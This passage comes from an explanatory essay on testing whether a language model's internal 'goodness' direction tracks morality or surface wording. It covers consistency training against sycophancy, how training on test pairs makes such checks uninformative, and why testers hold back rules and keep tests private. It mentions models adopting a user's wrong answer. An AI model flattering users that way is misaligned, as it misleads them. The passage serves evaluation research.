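over all layers and over the tokens at the end that both prompts share. Both methods made models less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer, without lowering their scores on a general knowledge exam. But Irpan and colleagues note that consistency training teaches no new good behaviour. If the answer to the clean prompt is wrong, the model learns to repeat the mistake.

Someone could use the same method on moral cases, pairing a plain description of Ana's default with a formal one, or Ana's default with Eva's. The model might well become fairer, but the checks would become much less informative. For any direction w and any two texts x and y,

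|w·h(x) − w·h(y)| ≤ ‖w‖ × ‖h(x) − h(y)‖

If training makes the activations for x and y nearly identical, their scores will be nearly the same along every direction of a given length, including one that used to track formality. In the earlier Bayesian example, a goodness direction passed 90% of the time and a surface feature 2%, so a pass multiplied the odds of goodness against the surface feature by 45. If training raises both figures to 99%, a pass doesn't change those odds.

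Training can also hide the tester's own mistakes, such as wrongly treating the two descriptions of the hens' farm as the same case. Training on such pairs removes the gap that could have led the tester to reconsider, and the model may lose a distinction it used to make.

### Holding some rules back

The remedy is to keep some tests out of both the search and the training, holding back whole rules as well as individual pairs. For example, a tester could find a direction using only rewordings and then test it on swapped names. Consistency on one rule often doesn't carry over to another, as Paleka and colleagues found with their forecaster, so a pass on a held-back rule is informative.

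The rule must be one the direction could fail. Transitivity doesn't qualify when each case is scored separately, because such scores are always transitive. A rule that follows from those already used doesn't qualify either. If training has already made the plain version of a case match both the formal and slangy versions, comparing those two with each other adds almost nothing.

Testing a direction against a held-back rule still can't show whether it tracks goodness or some group's moral opinions, since a direction for either would usually pass. Telling them apart requires cases where the two disagree.

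Outside testers may not know which rewordings and swaps a developer used in training. It is therefore safer for them to write new ones after the model is finished and keep them private, since published tests can end up in the next model's training data.
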